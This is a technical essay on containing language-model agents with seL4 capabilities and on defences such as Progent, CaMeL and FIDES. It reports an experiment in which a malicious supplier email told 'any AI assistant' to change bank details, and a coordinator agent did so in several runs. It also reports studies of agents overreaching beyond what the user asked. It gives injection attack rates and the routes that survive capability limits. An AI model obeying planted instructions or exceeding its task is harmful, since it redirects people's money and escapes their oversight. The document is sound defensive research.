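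The claim that no AI can do what is provably impossible holds for seL4 only while the proofs' assumptions are true. Under those assumptions, no component can break integrity through kernel calls, however able it is. But a more able component would be better at finding a false assumption, and the cache bug went unnoticed for years in a verified kernel. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expect hostile AI to find and exploit weaknesses wherever no proof rules them out. On a verified seL4 configuration, such an AI would have fewer than 2,000 lines of unproved kernel code to search, compared with tens of millions of lines in Linux, though it could also look for weaknesses in the hardware, the drivers and the policy.

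Tegmark and Omohundro also write that it is "quite easy" to specify formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Meeting that specification would not stop an attack through the hidden sentence in the stranger's PDF, because the assistant that obeys the sentence already holds valid capabilities.

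## Language-model agents run on seL4

seL4's theorems don't show how much harm a prompt injection can do. The harm depends on which capabilities the designer hands out and how often the model obeys, and people have to measure both in tests. Alhindi ran such tests in November 2026, in what appears to be the first study of teams of language-model agents on seL4.

### One protection domain for each agent and tool

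Agent frameworks usually run all their agents and tools in one process, so an attacker who takes over one agent gets the rights of all the others. Alhindi used the Microkit to put each agent and each tool in its own protection domain. An agent's domain runs the usual agent loop in MicroPython, a small version of Python. The model can also pass a task to another agent. Each tool is a small C program that controls one resource, such as the firm's bank account.

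An agent calls a tool over a channel, and the kernel blocks calls on channels the agent doesn't have. Where access to a whole tool would give an agent too much authority, Alhindi splits the tool into functions, each with its own channel. The bank tool, for example, has four functions, which report the account's status, add a payee, approve a payment and make a payment. The badge on each call identifies the agent and the function.

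Agents hand each other work through shared memory rather than over these channels, because a caller on a channel has to wait for the reply and an agent may take minutes. Two agents that are allowed to work together share a pair of memory regions. The agent that assigns the work can write to one region and only read the other, and the agent that receives it has the reverse rights. The region a message is in therefore shows which agent wrote it, and no third agent can read or change the message.

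If an agent tries to write to a region it may only read, the kernel reports the fault to a supervisor, a separate protection domain that can stop any one agent while the others keep running. Each agent has its own budget of processor time, and tools run on their caller's budget.

### The accounts-payable team

Alhindi's main example is a team of agents that pays suppliers for a small firm. The user talks to a coordinator, which splits the work among other agents. The email agent reads messages from suppliers. The invoice agent gets the invoices from the email agent and compares each one with the firm's orders and receipts. The approval agent then approves the payment, and the payment agent makes it.

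| Agent | What it can call |
|---|---|
| Email | Inbox (read-only) |
| Invoice | Firm's records (read-only), ledger |
| Coordinator | Bank status, adding a payee, ledger, stopping an agent |
| Approval | Firm's records (read-only), approving a payment, ledger |
| Payment | Bank status, making a payment, ledger |

The ledger records who did what, and agents can add entries but not change old ones. The team also has a calculator.

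The email agent can't pay anyone, even if an email tells it to. An attacker who takes over the payment agent can't pay an invoice that the approval agent has not approved. This split gives less protection against a fooled model, because both agents use the same model and can receive the same misleading text.

The designer lists each agent's tools and peer agents in a short policy file, and Alhindi's generator turns it into a Microkit system description. The complete system has 22 protection domains. Eleven contain drivers and networking code, and the other eleven are the five agents, the five tools and the supervisor.

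### The Rule of Two

Each agent in the team has little access, but that does not make the team safe as a whole. To test this, Alhindi started from a rule of thumb in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
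- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The attack works because the assistant has all three properties. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep private data out of its reach, or have a person check each draft before it goes out. If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person to approve the agent's actions, or some other reliable check.

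If any of the PDFs is private, the folder-and-report assistant needs all three, because it also reads strangers' text and writes a file. Under Meta's rule, the user should therefore check the report. Meta acknowledges that people sometimes approve things without reading them, and that an agent can follow the rule and still give a false answer.

### Checking the team before it runs

Alhindi gives each function one of three labels. U means it returns untrusted input, P means it returns private data, and C means it changes something or sends something out. The inbox is U because anyone can write to it. The firm's records and the bank status are P. Approving, paying, adding a payee, writing to the ledger and stopping an agent are C. The email agent therefore has only U, and each of the other four has P and C. Individually, all five agents follow the rule.

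However, the agents also pass text to one another. Alhindi wrote a program that draws the team as a graph, with an arrow from agent x to agent y if x can write to a memory region that y reads, or to a tool that y reads from. The program builds the graph from the Microkit system description and the capDL list of capabilities. The kernel enforces both, so no agent can use a channel or shared region that the graph leaves out.

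Let R(U) be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach along the arrows, and R(P) the set that private data can reach. Let F(a) be the set of functions that agent a can call. The team breaks the rule if there is an agent a such that

a ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P) and F(a) contains a function labelled C.

For the accounts-payable team, the calculation goes like this:

1. Untrusted text starts at the email agent, which can pass it to the invoice agent.
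2. The invoice agent can pass it to the coordinator. It can also write it in the ledger, which the approval and payment agents read. R(U) therefore contains all five agents.
3. Private data starts at the other four agents. The invoice agent can include some in a task for the email agent, so R(P) also contains all five.
4. Every agent except the email agent has a function labelled C, so four of the five break the rule.

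This is a worst-case result, like Miller's topology bound, and it doesn't show how serious each problem is. The invoice agent fails because it can write a misleading note in the ledger, just as the payment agent fails because it can spend the firm's money. Almost any team that reads outside text and does useful work with private data will fail somewhere, so the check is probably most useful for comparing designs.

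Alhindi traced the problem to the email agent, whose model reads everything a supplier writes. The team needs only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, so Alhindi replaced the agent with a parser, an ordinary program that extracts those four fields. No model in the new team reads the emails, and the team passes the check.

The new team passes partly because the checking program assumes the parser returns only checked fields, so it doesn't trace untrusted text through the parser. If the parser accepted any text as a supplier's name, an attacker could put an instruction there and the team would still pass. The parser also can't handle unusual messages, so a person would have to deal with a supplier that really had changed banks.

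### Forty runs of each team

To test whether the path in the graph was a real danger, Alhindi put a malicious email in the team's mailbox. It came from a supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the account, and contained a genuine invoice for six office chairs. It also gave details of a new bank account and included an instruction for "any AI assistant" to change the supplier's account at the bank before approving the invoice. The mailbox also held two legitimate invoices from other suppliers. Alhindi asked the coordinator to process the mailbox, and ran each team 40 times from a fresh start.

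In the original team, the note reached the coordinator in 23 runs, and in 7 of them the coordinator changed the supplier's account. In one run it also replaced the accounts of the two honest suppliers. The attacker received no money, because the approval agent had already approved each invoice with the old account. But the next payment to that supplier would have gone to the new account.

The kernel allowed every step, because the email agent may report to the invoice agent, the invoice agent may report to the coordinator, and the coordinator may add payees. Badges would not have helped an investigator much, because they correctly identify the coordinator as the caller but don't identify the email that prompted the call.

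In the team with the parser, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 7 to 0 about once in 85 experiments (Fisher's exact test). The rate of 7 in 40 applies to one email, one team and one model, and a more persuasive email might have succeeded more often.

### The AgentDojo test

The larger experiment used *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark for measuring prompt injection. Its four simulated settings, called suites, are an office workspace, the chat program Slack, travel booking and banking. Each test case combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill when the data contains a planted instruction to send the attacker as much money as possible.

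The benchmark puts the planted text inside realistic content, such as the body of an email (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). Ordinary code then checks the simulated world to see whether the agent finished the task and whether the attack succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted text might fool it too.

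Alhindi used the banking and Slack suites. Banking has 16 tasks and 9 attacker goals, and Slack has 21 tasks and 5 goals, which gives

16 × 9 + 21 × 5 = 249 attack cases,

plus the 37 tasks with no attack. Alhindi ran everything three times, with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as the model.

The agent ran in a protection domain on seL4, and the simulated world stayed on the host computer. A proxy between them had a separate channel for each of the benchmark's functions. When the agent called a function it had a channel for, the proxy issued a signed ticket and the host ran the function once. In one set-up the agent had a channel for every function, and in the other it had channels only for the functions its task needed. The model's prompt listed every function in both, so the set-ups differed only in the agent's capabilities.

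| | Every function | Only the task's functions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 48% (358 of 747) | 7% (52 of 747) |
| Tasks done under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks done with no attack | 68% | 58% |

Moving the agent to seL4 made little difference by itself, since attacks succeeded in 52% of cases when the agent ran on the host as usual. With the limited capabilities, the fooled model made 2,095 calls to functions it had no channel for, and the kernel refused them all.

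Of the 358 attacks that worked with every function available, the kernel stopped 233 by refusing a call the attack needed. Another 90 failed without such a refusal, for instance because the model did not act on the planted text that time. The other 35 still succeeded, as did 17 that had failed when every function was available. All 52 successful attacks used only functions that the user's task required. About half used the function for sending money, which the agent needed to pay a bill and which accepts any recipient.

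Alhindi reports no statistically significant loss in completed tasks (p-values were about 0.27), but 37 tasks are too few to rule out a real loss. A fall from 68% to 58% would mean that the agent fails about one in seven of the tasks it used to finish. Some failures occurred because the model tried to call a function that was listed in its prompt but that it had no right to call. Removing those functions from the prompt might recover some of the lost tasks.

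### Attack code inside the domain

A fooled model doesn't always make every call that an attack requires. Alhindi therefore also tested a hostile component by replacing the model with a script inside the same protection domain. The script did the user's task and, once the planted text appeared, made every call the attacker's goal needed. The script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases when every function was available. When only the task's functions were available, the kernel stopped 181 of those 248 attacks (73%). It stopped 80% of the attacks in the Slack suite and 68% in banking.

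Most of this result is predictable by comparing the functions each attack needs with those each task needs. The test does show that the system enforced the lists correctly, but the script only attempted the benchmark's goals and did not test the kernel or the proxy for bugs.

The capabilities left 67 attacks (27%) possible, which is a better measure of their effect than the 7% that gpt-4o-mini carried out. The model carried out fewer because it did not always follow the planted text or complete every step. A model that followed planted text more reliably, or a more persuasive attacker, could raise the figure from 7% towards 27% with the same capabilities.

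A much simpler defence has produced a similar figure for a fooled model. Debenedetti and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the tools for each task before it read any untrusted data, then removed the other tools. Attacks succeeded in 7.5% of cases across all four suites. An ordinary harness can restrict tools this way, so the fall to 7% alone is not a reason to use seL4. seL4 has the advantage that its limits also apply to a hostile component.

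### Who chooses the functions

Alhindi took the list of functions for each task from AgentDojo's reference solution, and calls this a best case. Outside a benchmark, somebody has to choose the functions without knowing the solution, and would probably allow more. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that for some tasks nobody can make the list in advance, because the result of one call determines what the agent should do next.

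Those tasks may also be the easiest to attack. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks for the same suites, grouped the banking tasks by how much the user left the agent to decide. Against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases in the most open group and 13.9% in the fully specified group. A designer may therefore have to give an agent the most functions for the tasks in which a hidden instruction is most likely to work.

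Because the Microkit fixes all capabilities in advance, an assistant that switches between paying bills and answering chat messages would need a separate domain for each kind of work, or one domain with both sets of functions. The accounts-payable team doesn't have this problem because each agent always does the same job.

### Newer models and stronger attackers

gpt-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and most current models follow ready-made injections much less often. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tried fixed attacks from AgentDojo on seven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. A single attempt succeeded in at most 2.2% of cases. They inserted the instructions without any persuasive wording around them, which may have made the attacks weaker than Alhindi's.

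*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) found that the high attack success rates in papers on computer-using agents come mostly from retired models. None of 140 multi-step attacks on browser tasks worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In a coding test, however, handwritten attacks on the same models succeeded up to 100% of the time. *INFUSE* (2026) also found uneven progress. Attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average, but 26.3% of runs with GPT-5 and 8.4% with the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

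If Alhindi repeated the AgentDojo test with a current model, attacks might succeed in only a few per cent of cases even without limits, so the kernel would have little to stop. But real attackers can revise a text that fails. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test with browser agents, the original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks. An attacker that adapted its text over up to 64 attempts per task succeeded on 30.66% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 65.23% against GPT-5.5. For goals that required changing something, the rates were 7.9% and 28.52%.

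*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger attacker, a group of 16 agents that shared notes on what had worked. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model tested, withstood every attack in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 attempts and in 66% over the full budget of up to 320. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each did so in only 1%. The Gemini models ran without the extra defences Google normally adds.

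In Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios, the attacker always wants a tool from a different field than the user's task. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker plants text telling the agent to record someone's blood pressure. An agent that held capabilities only for the functions its task needs could not make that call, even if the attacker had completely fooled its model. Per-function capabilities should therefore stop all these attacks, though nobody has run this test on seL4.

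They do much less against attacks that stay close to the user's task. In one of Gong and colleagues' banking examples, the planted text raises the amount of a recurring payment from 50 to 51 without changing the recipient. A capability for the payment function allows both amounts. In AgentDojo's suites, attacks that aimed for a plausible error succeeded within three attempts in 7.5% of cases on Claude Opus 5 and 32.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks that aimed for a harmful result succeeded in 2.8% to 12.8% of cases, depending on the model.

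### The prototype

Alhindi ran the experiments on QEMU, a program that imitates other hardware, using a debug build of seL4 for 64-bit Arm with the MCS scheduler. No security proof covers MCS, so the experiments tested seL4 without proven security guarantees. Even on a fully verified kernel, the supervisor would need to be checked separately, as the launcher would, because it has Control over every agent.

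The agents reach their model through a relay, a program on the host that holds the key to the model service and handles every conversation with it. QEMU, not seL4, restricts which network addresses the agents can reach. An attacker who took over the relay could read any private records the agents send to the model and forge its replies, but each agent would still have only its own channels. Alhindi suggests moving the relay into a Linux virtual machine on seL4.

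Alhindi did not measure speed, because timings from an emulator would not reflect real hardware. Setup may be a bigger obstacle than speed. A team that creates new agents as it works would need a check that follows each change.

The capDL report for the small accounts-payable team is 60,207 lines long, so a reviewer has to rely on the checking program instead of reading the report. Alhindi also cites studies of CHERI, a processor design with built-in capabilities, in which developers understood capabilities in principle but had trouble using them in code.

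As of early December 2026, the study is a month old, and no other group appears to have published a replication or a reply.

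## Harm done with authority the task needs

A capability to a bank's payment function lets its holder pay anyone. About half of the attacks that succeeded despite the limited capabilities in Alhindi's AgentDojo test exploited this.

Payments are the clearest case, but not the only one. A hotel's web page might persuade an agent to book that hotel instead of a better one, and the agent would be using its booking right as the designer intended. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), which limits agents' tool calls, excludes such attacks from its scope because they need nothing beyond what the task requires.

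### Why the isolation theorems permit it

Suppose the payment agent in the accounts-payable team could make either of these calls:

```
pay(chair supplier, £840)
pay(attacker, £840)
```

The agent makes both calls through the same endpoint capability, and only the contents of the message differ. In the policy for seL4's integrity theorem, both calls match the same arrow, from the payment agent to the bank's endpoint. An arrow doesn't specify a payee, so the theorem holds whichever call the agent makes. The confidentiality theorem doesn't help either, because the agent needs information from the invoice, so the policy must let the agent receive it.

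A separate proof about the bank tool could show that it pays only accounts on its list. The right account for a given payment depends on what the firm owes and to whom, and the kernel has no record of either. A program that can check payment details has to enforce any tighter limit.

### Payees and limits in the capability

The most direct method is to put the details of the payment into the capability. The agent then holds a right to pay the chair supplier up to £840, instead of a general right to pay. This would require no changes to seL4. The bank tool already looks up each call's badge in a table. That table could also hold a payee and a remaining sum for each badge, and the agent would send only an amount.

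Suppose the firm has £40,000 in its account and owes £840 for chairs, £95 for paper and £310 for cleaning, or £1,245 in total. If an attacker controls the payment agent completely, these are the largest sums that could leave the account:

| What the capability allows | To an outsider | To the chair supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Any payee, any sum | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Any payee, £1,245 in total | £1,245 | £1,245 |
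| The three suppliers, any sum | nothing | £40,000 |
| Each supplier, up to the sum owed | nothing | £840 |

With the narrowest capability, the chair supplier can receive only what the firm owes it. Such a limit would also stop the attack Gong and colleagues tried, which raised a recurring payment from 50 to 51.

If a program copies the capability's figures from the invoice, a supplier that writes £8,400 gets a capability for £8,400. The firm's own order is a better source because it states the price before any invoice arrives. The capability should also contain the account number itself. If a malicious email got the supplier's account changed, as in Alhindi's accounts-payable test, a capability to pay "the chair supplier" would send £840 to the attacker.

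Someone also has to keep the limits current. A firm with 400 suppliers would need 400 entries, and any program that updates them becomes part of the trusted computing base. Some arguments can't be bounded this way. For example, a designer can fix an email's recipient but can't ensure that its text is true by setting a numerical limit.

### Letting the user's choice grant the right

When a user picks a file in an "Open" dialog, the choice shows which file the program should have. A *powerbox* is a trusted program that displays the dialog and then gives the requesting program a capability to the chosen file and no other. Similarly, macOS uses a separate system process to draw the dialog for sandboxed applications, and the user's selection extends the application's access to that file. The user does no extra work, since they had to choose the file anyway.

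This suits the folder-and-report job well. The assistant asks for a folder to read and a file to write, and the user answers in two dialogs without writing a policy. For the accounts-payable team, a trusted window could list the firm's unpaid orders, and ticking one would create a capability to pay its supplier the amount due.

But a user who has checked and approved every order has done much of the agent's work. A powerbox works best when the user can name the things involved at the start, and helps little when the task is to find them. Users may also grant too much access, for instance by selecting their whole home folder to avoid a second dialog. A fooled assistant could ask for the folder that holds the private keys and give a plausible reason. The powerbox should therefore show its own description of the access the user is about to grant, and mark the assistant's explanation as unverified.

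### Rights that run out

The launcher can also issue capabilities for one job and revoke them when the job ends. The small program that counted ten reads for the folder-and-report assistant could also check a clock, so that a right to pay the chair supplier works only once and expires at six o'clock.

Expiry prevents an attacker from using a right that somebody forgot to withdraw. It does much less against prompt injection, because the model may act seconds after reading the planted text, while the right is still valid. A use count limits the damage to one payment instead of fifty. If the attacker uses up the only payment, the legitimate one fails, and the firm can at least see that something is wrong.

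Tight limits can also break legitimate tasks. If the connection drops during a payment, the agent may not know whether the bank made it, and a retry would need a second use of the right. The bank tool can solve this by giving each payment a number and treating a repeated number as the same payment. A task that outlasts its rights is harder to handle, because renewing them automatically removes the protection and asking the user means another prompt.

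### Asking a person

Unlike the kernel, a person who knows what the firm owes can recognise a wrong payee, but people stop reading the approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding assistant's permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

Anthropic's controlled experiment is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the assistant, and in each session replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

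Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with that check. The testers may also have been less careful than usual, because they were not working on their own projects. The check let through about one dangerous command in nine, so it is not a firm limit either.

Prompting users less often does not necessarily improve their decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed each action individually.

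The rules failed mainly because users put off deciding, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when prompted. The agent overreached without any attacker, so the result is also relevant to a model that misjudges its task.

Prompts are often hard to judge as well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo the action.

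People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve something larger. Users of Anthropic's assistant reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests, though many may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger.

### When the task is open

Least authority presumes a known task, so payee limits, powerboxes and expiring rights all work better when someone knows beforehand what the task involves. But people use agents largely because the task is open-ended. Anthropic acknowledges this problem with its own sandbox in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new ability.

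Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to do whatever Alice asks in her email "TODOs for the week". At the start, the only right the agent clearly needs is to find that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. The agent now needs three more tools, for reading messages, finding the user's Slack name and posting to Slack. This legitimate request for more rights arrives through the email, the same route an attack would use.

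Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, made this distinction precise. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences, ending in a reply to the user, that solve a task when the stored data is d. The task is *data independent* if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅,

where the intersection covers every possible d. One fixed sequence then works whatever the data turns out to be. Forwarding the top three emails to a colleague is data independent. Creating a calendar event only if one of the emails asks for a meeting is not.

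In AgentDojo, the authority a task needs depends on data the agent reads in only 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. For those tasks, a designer has to grant more authority than any one case needs, refuse the task, or let outside text influence what the agent may do.

### Rules written by a model

Outside text can lead Progent to tighten its policy, but loosening it requires somebody's approval. A policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments, such as "allow Slack messages if the recipient is alice". The program that checks calls against the rules contains no language model. It applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that no rule covers.

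A language model writes and updates the policy:

1. It reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the first policy. It has not yet seen any outside text.
2. After each tool call, it decides whether the policy might need to change. It sees the call at this stage but not the result.
3. If a change might be needed, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. An automatic logic solver compares the two policies. Write A(P) for the set of calls that policy P allows. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy P′ takes effect at once.
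5. If P′ allows any call that P did not, the change needs approval.

In the example, adding the three extra tools in response to Alice's email widens the policy, so it needs approval. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is alice, Progent narrows the Slack rule to that recipient without asking for approval. If a later email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, adding the email tool would widen the policy again, and the approver can refuse.

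With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo widened the policy, so a person would seldom have to approve one.

For those results, Shi and colleagues approved every wider policy automatically to imitate a careless user. The solver's comparison therefore blocked nothing, and the rates were low because the model wrote sensible rules even after reading planted text. The first policy alone, written before the agent read anything, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. Attacks aimed at the update step raised the rate only slightly.

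No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every wider one. But this reviewer never granted an unrestricted right to send money and always rejected malicious addresses. Few real users would probably be this careful, given that the testers approved 86% of dangerous commands.

The guarantee applies to changes in the policy, but the initial policy can be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that Progent does not defend against attacks on the agent's text output.

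### Tools that do more than their descriptions

A rule about a tool's name and arguments also assumes that the tool does what its description says. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) gives the example of a file-writing tool that also sends usage statistics over the network. A policy that allows the tool would also allow the hidden transmission.

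A program first analyses a tool's source code and lists every kind of effect the tool could have, such as writing a file or using the network. The analysis can't determine which file, because the path is known only when somebody calls the tool. The tool's developer therefore wraps each such operation in a small sandbox, which receives limits for that particular call, such as writing only inside the project folder. The analysis also checks that the developer has not left out a sandbox or tampered with its limits. The user's own machine compares the list of effects with the policy before each call.

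Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three coding scenarios, each in a harmless and a harmful version. In one, the agent copies a settings file into a project and later publishes the project on GitHub, which is harmful only if the file contains a secret key. The combined method gave the right answer in all six cases. One fixed sandbox around the whole tool server allowed two of the harmful versions and blocked a harmless one. Code analysis alone blocked all three harmful versions but also blocked a harmless one.

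Six cases show that the idea can work, but they are too few to show how often it would. The prototype handles tools written in Rust, and the same analysis would be harder in Python or JavaScript. The prototype also needs special hardware or a similar method to confirm that a remote server is running the analysed code. Most importantly, the experiment assumed that a correct policy already existed for every call, and finding that policy is the hard part of an open-ended task.

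On seL4, a file-writing tool in a domain without a network channel could not send statistics, whatever its code contained. The Brown method adds more for a tool that needs the network, such as one that publishes code.

### A planner that never reads the email

Payee limits and Progent's rules restrict which values a call may contain. Another approach restricts where those values may come from. For example, an agent may use an account number from the firm's records but not one from a stranger's email. Capabilities can't express this rule, because once the agent has read both numbers, nothing in its message to the bank tool shows which one it copied.

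In 2025, a group led by Edoardo Debenedetti introduced a system for this called CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"). Its "capabilities" are tags on values, not references to objects. Each tag records where the value came from and who may see it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes how the system splits the work between two models. The *privileged* model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text, and its answers must fit a fixed format. An ordinary program runs the plan and checks the tags before every tool call.

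If the user asks the system to pay the chair supplier's latest invoice, the plan might look like this:

```
payee  = records.account("chair supplier")
email  = inbox.latest(sender="chair supplier")
amount = quarantined_model(email, "invoice total", number)
pay(payee, amount)
```

The privileged model writes all four lines before the quarantined model reads the email. A planted instruction to pay someone else can mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return a number. A tag on `payee` shows that it came from the user's request and the firm's records, while the tag on `amount` shows that it came from the email. If the plan had taken the account number from the email, a policy could block the payment because of the account number's tag.

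By default, CaMeL blocks any call with untrusted data in its arguments, so it would also block this payment. The designer would have to write an exception, perhaps allowing an amount from an email if it is no higher than the amount on the firm's order.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small formal language for agents, uses it to model this design, and proves a version of noninterference. This means that an attacker who changes the untrusted data cannot change any value that the system treats as trusted.

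Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, while *ConfGuard* (2026) reports 77%. Tallam and Miller attribute many of the failures to the default rule, which treats all untrusted data as equally risky.

The design assumes that the user's request is harmless, an assumption that fails if the user pastes in text from a stranger. Information can also leak through the plan's behaviour. If a plan fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, whoever runs the website can learn the number by counting the visits. A plan may also contain a choice, such as paying at once if the invoice is overdue and waiting otherwise. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to teams of agents, points out that untrusted data can then determine which branch runs, although it can't add a new one.

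False data is a larger problem than hidden instructions. An attacker who gets the quarantined model to extract the wrong total does not need to change the plan. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that corrupt data this way, which succeeded in 49.1% of cases without a defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's two models alone and 23.1% with its policies as well. The policies added so little protection partly because a bug removed the tag marking a value as untrusted when the quarantined model extracted it.

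Somebody also has to write a policy for every tool. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) compared several defences but left CaMeL out of one of its two benchmarks because CaMeL's policies are specific to each benchmark. It also left out ROPE, a defence that accepts sensitive values only from trusted sources, because somebody would have had to review the sensitive arguments in 349 environments.

### Labels on everything the model reads

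A plan written in advance is awkward when the next step depends on what an email says. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, instead keeps the usual agent loop and labels every piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. A value that combines two sources is trusted only if both sources are, and only people who may read both may read the result.

FIDES also labels the whole conversation. Once the model has read an untrusted email, everything it produces counts as untrusted, because nobody can tell which words in the prompt influenced the reply. Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks that any action with consequences has a trusted origin and that any message goes only to people allowed to read its contents.

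These rules alone would stop most agents soon after they opened their first email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the main model and shows it the name of a variable instead. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. For the calendar task, the process goes like this:

1. The agent fetches three emails and sees only variable names where the text would be.
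2. It has the quarantined model answer whether any email asks for a meeting, with "yes" and "no" as the only possible answers.
3. It reads the answer. A policy can accept this, because one bit leaves no room for an instruction.
4. If the answer is "yes", the quarantined model puts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The agent passes that variable to the calendar tool.

An attacker could still cause a false meeting to appear, but could not make the agent send an email or move money.

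With GPT-4o, 152 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks, and 21 against FIDES with its checks switched off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. The checks therefore provided the security, and hiding the text let the agent complete more of its work under them. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
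|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four suites, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. It completed 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no protection. Models that handle the variables better should narrow this gap. Using OpenAI's o1 raised completion on the travel suite from 41% to 68%.

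The zero is also less impressive than it looks, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used. In practice, somebody has to decide which data to trust without knowing where attacks will come from. The rules also cover only direct data flows, so someone who can watch which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about a secret.

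Some tasks can't succeed under these rules. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment, as its policy requires. *Kairos* (2026) criticises label tracking for also blocking harmless actions, such as adding a summary of a downloaded paper to a local file.

CaMeL and FIDES also differ in how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) they add. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the number of tokens the undefended agent used. The FIDES version added 29.6 times that number, because it sent the whole history back to the planning model at every step.

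Neither design checks whether a value is plausible. *ConfGuard*, which protects agents that schedule machine maintenance, compares each value with a physical model of the machine. It notes that checks on origin and checks on plausibility reject different calls, so a system can use both. For an invoice, a limit based on the firm's own order would provide a similar plausibility check.

### A checker that no agent can bypass

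Progent, CaMeL and FIDES normally run as ordinary software on an ordinary operating system. A hostile component that shares a process with the checker could alter its rules, and one with its own route to the bank could ignore it. Alhindi suggests running such checks on seL4 in a trusted protection domain, but leaves this to future work. For a CaMeL-style system, the capabilities might look like this:

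| Component | What it can reach |
|---|---|
| Planner | Its model, the checker |
| Quarantined reader | Its model, memory shared with the checker |
| Checker | Inbox, firm's records, bank, quarantined reader |
| Inbox, records and bank tools | Only their own resources |

The checker runs the plan and is the only component with a capability to the bank tool, so a direct call from the planner to the bank would fail. The planner shares no memory with the inbox or the reader, so the kernel enforces the rule that the planner never reads an email. This holds only if the checker returns no email text to the planner, and if the program that connects the planner and the reader to their models keeps the two conversations separate.

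The checker has to store the tags itself. If the planner stored them, hostile code there could mark a stranger's account number as trusted. In a FIDES-style system, the agent may read some untrusted text, so it could also read an account number and rewrite it as if it were new. The checker should therefore give everything the agent writes the combined label of everything the agent has received.

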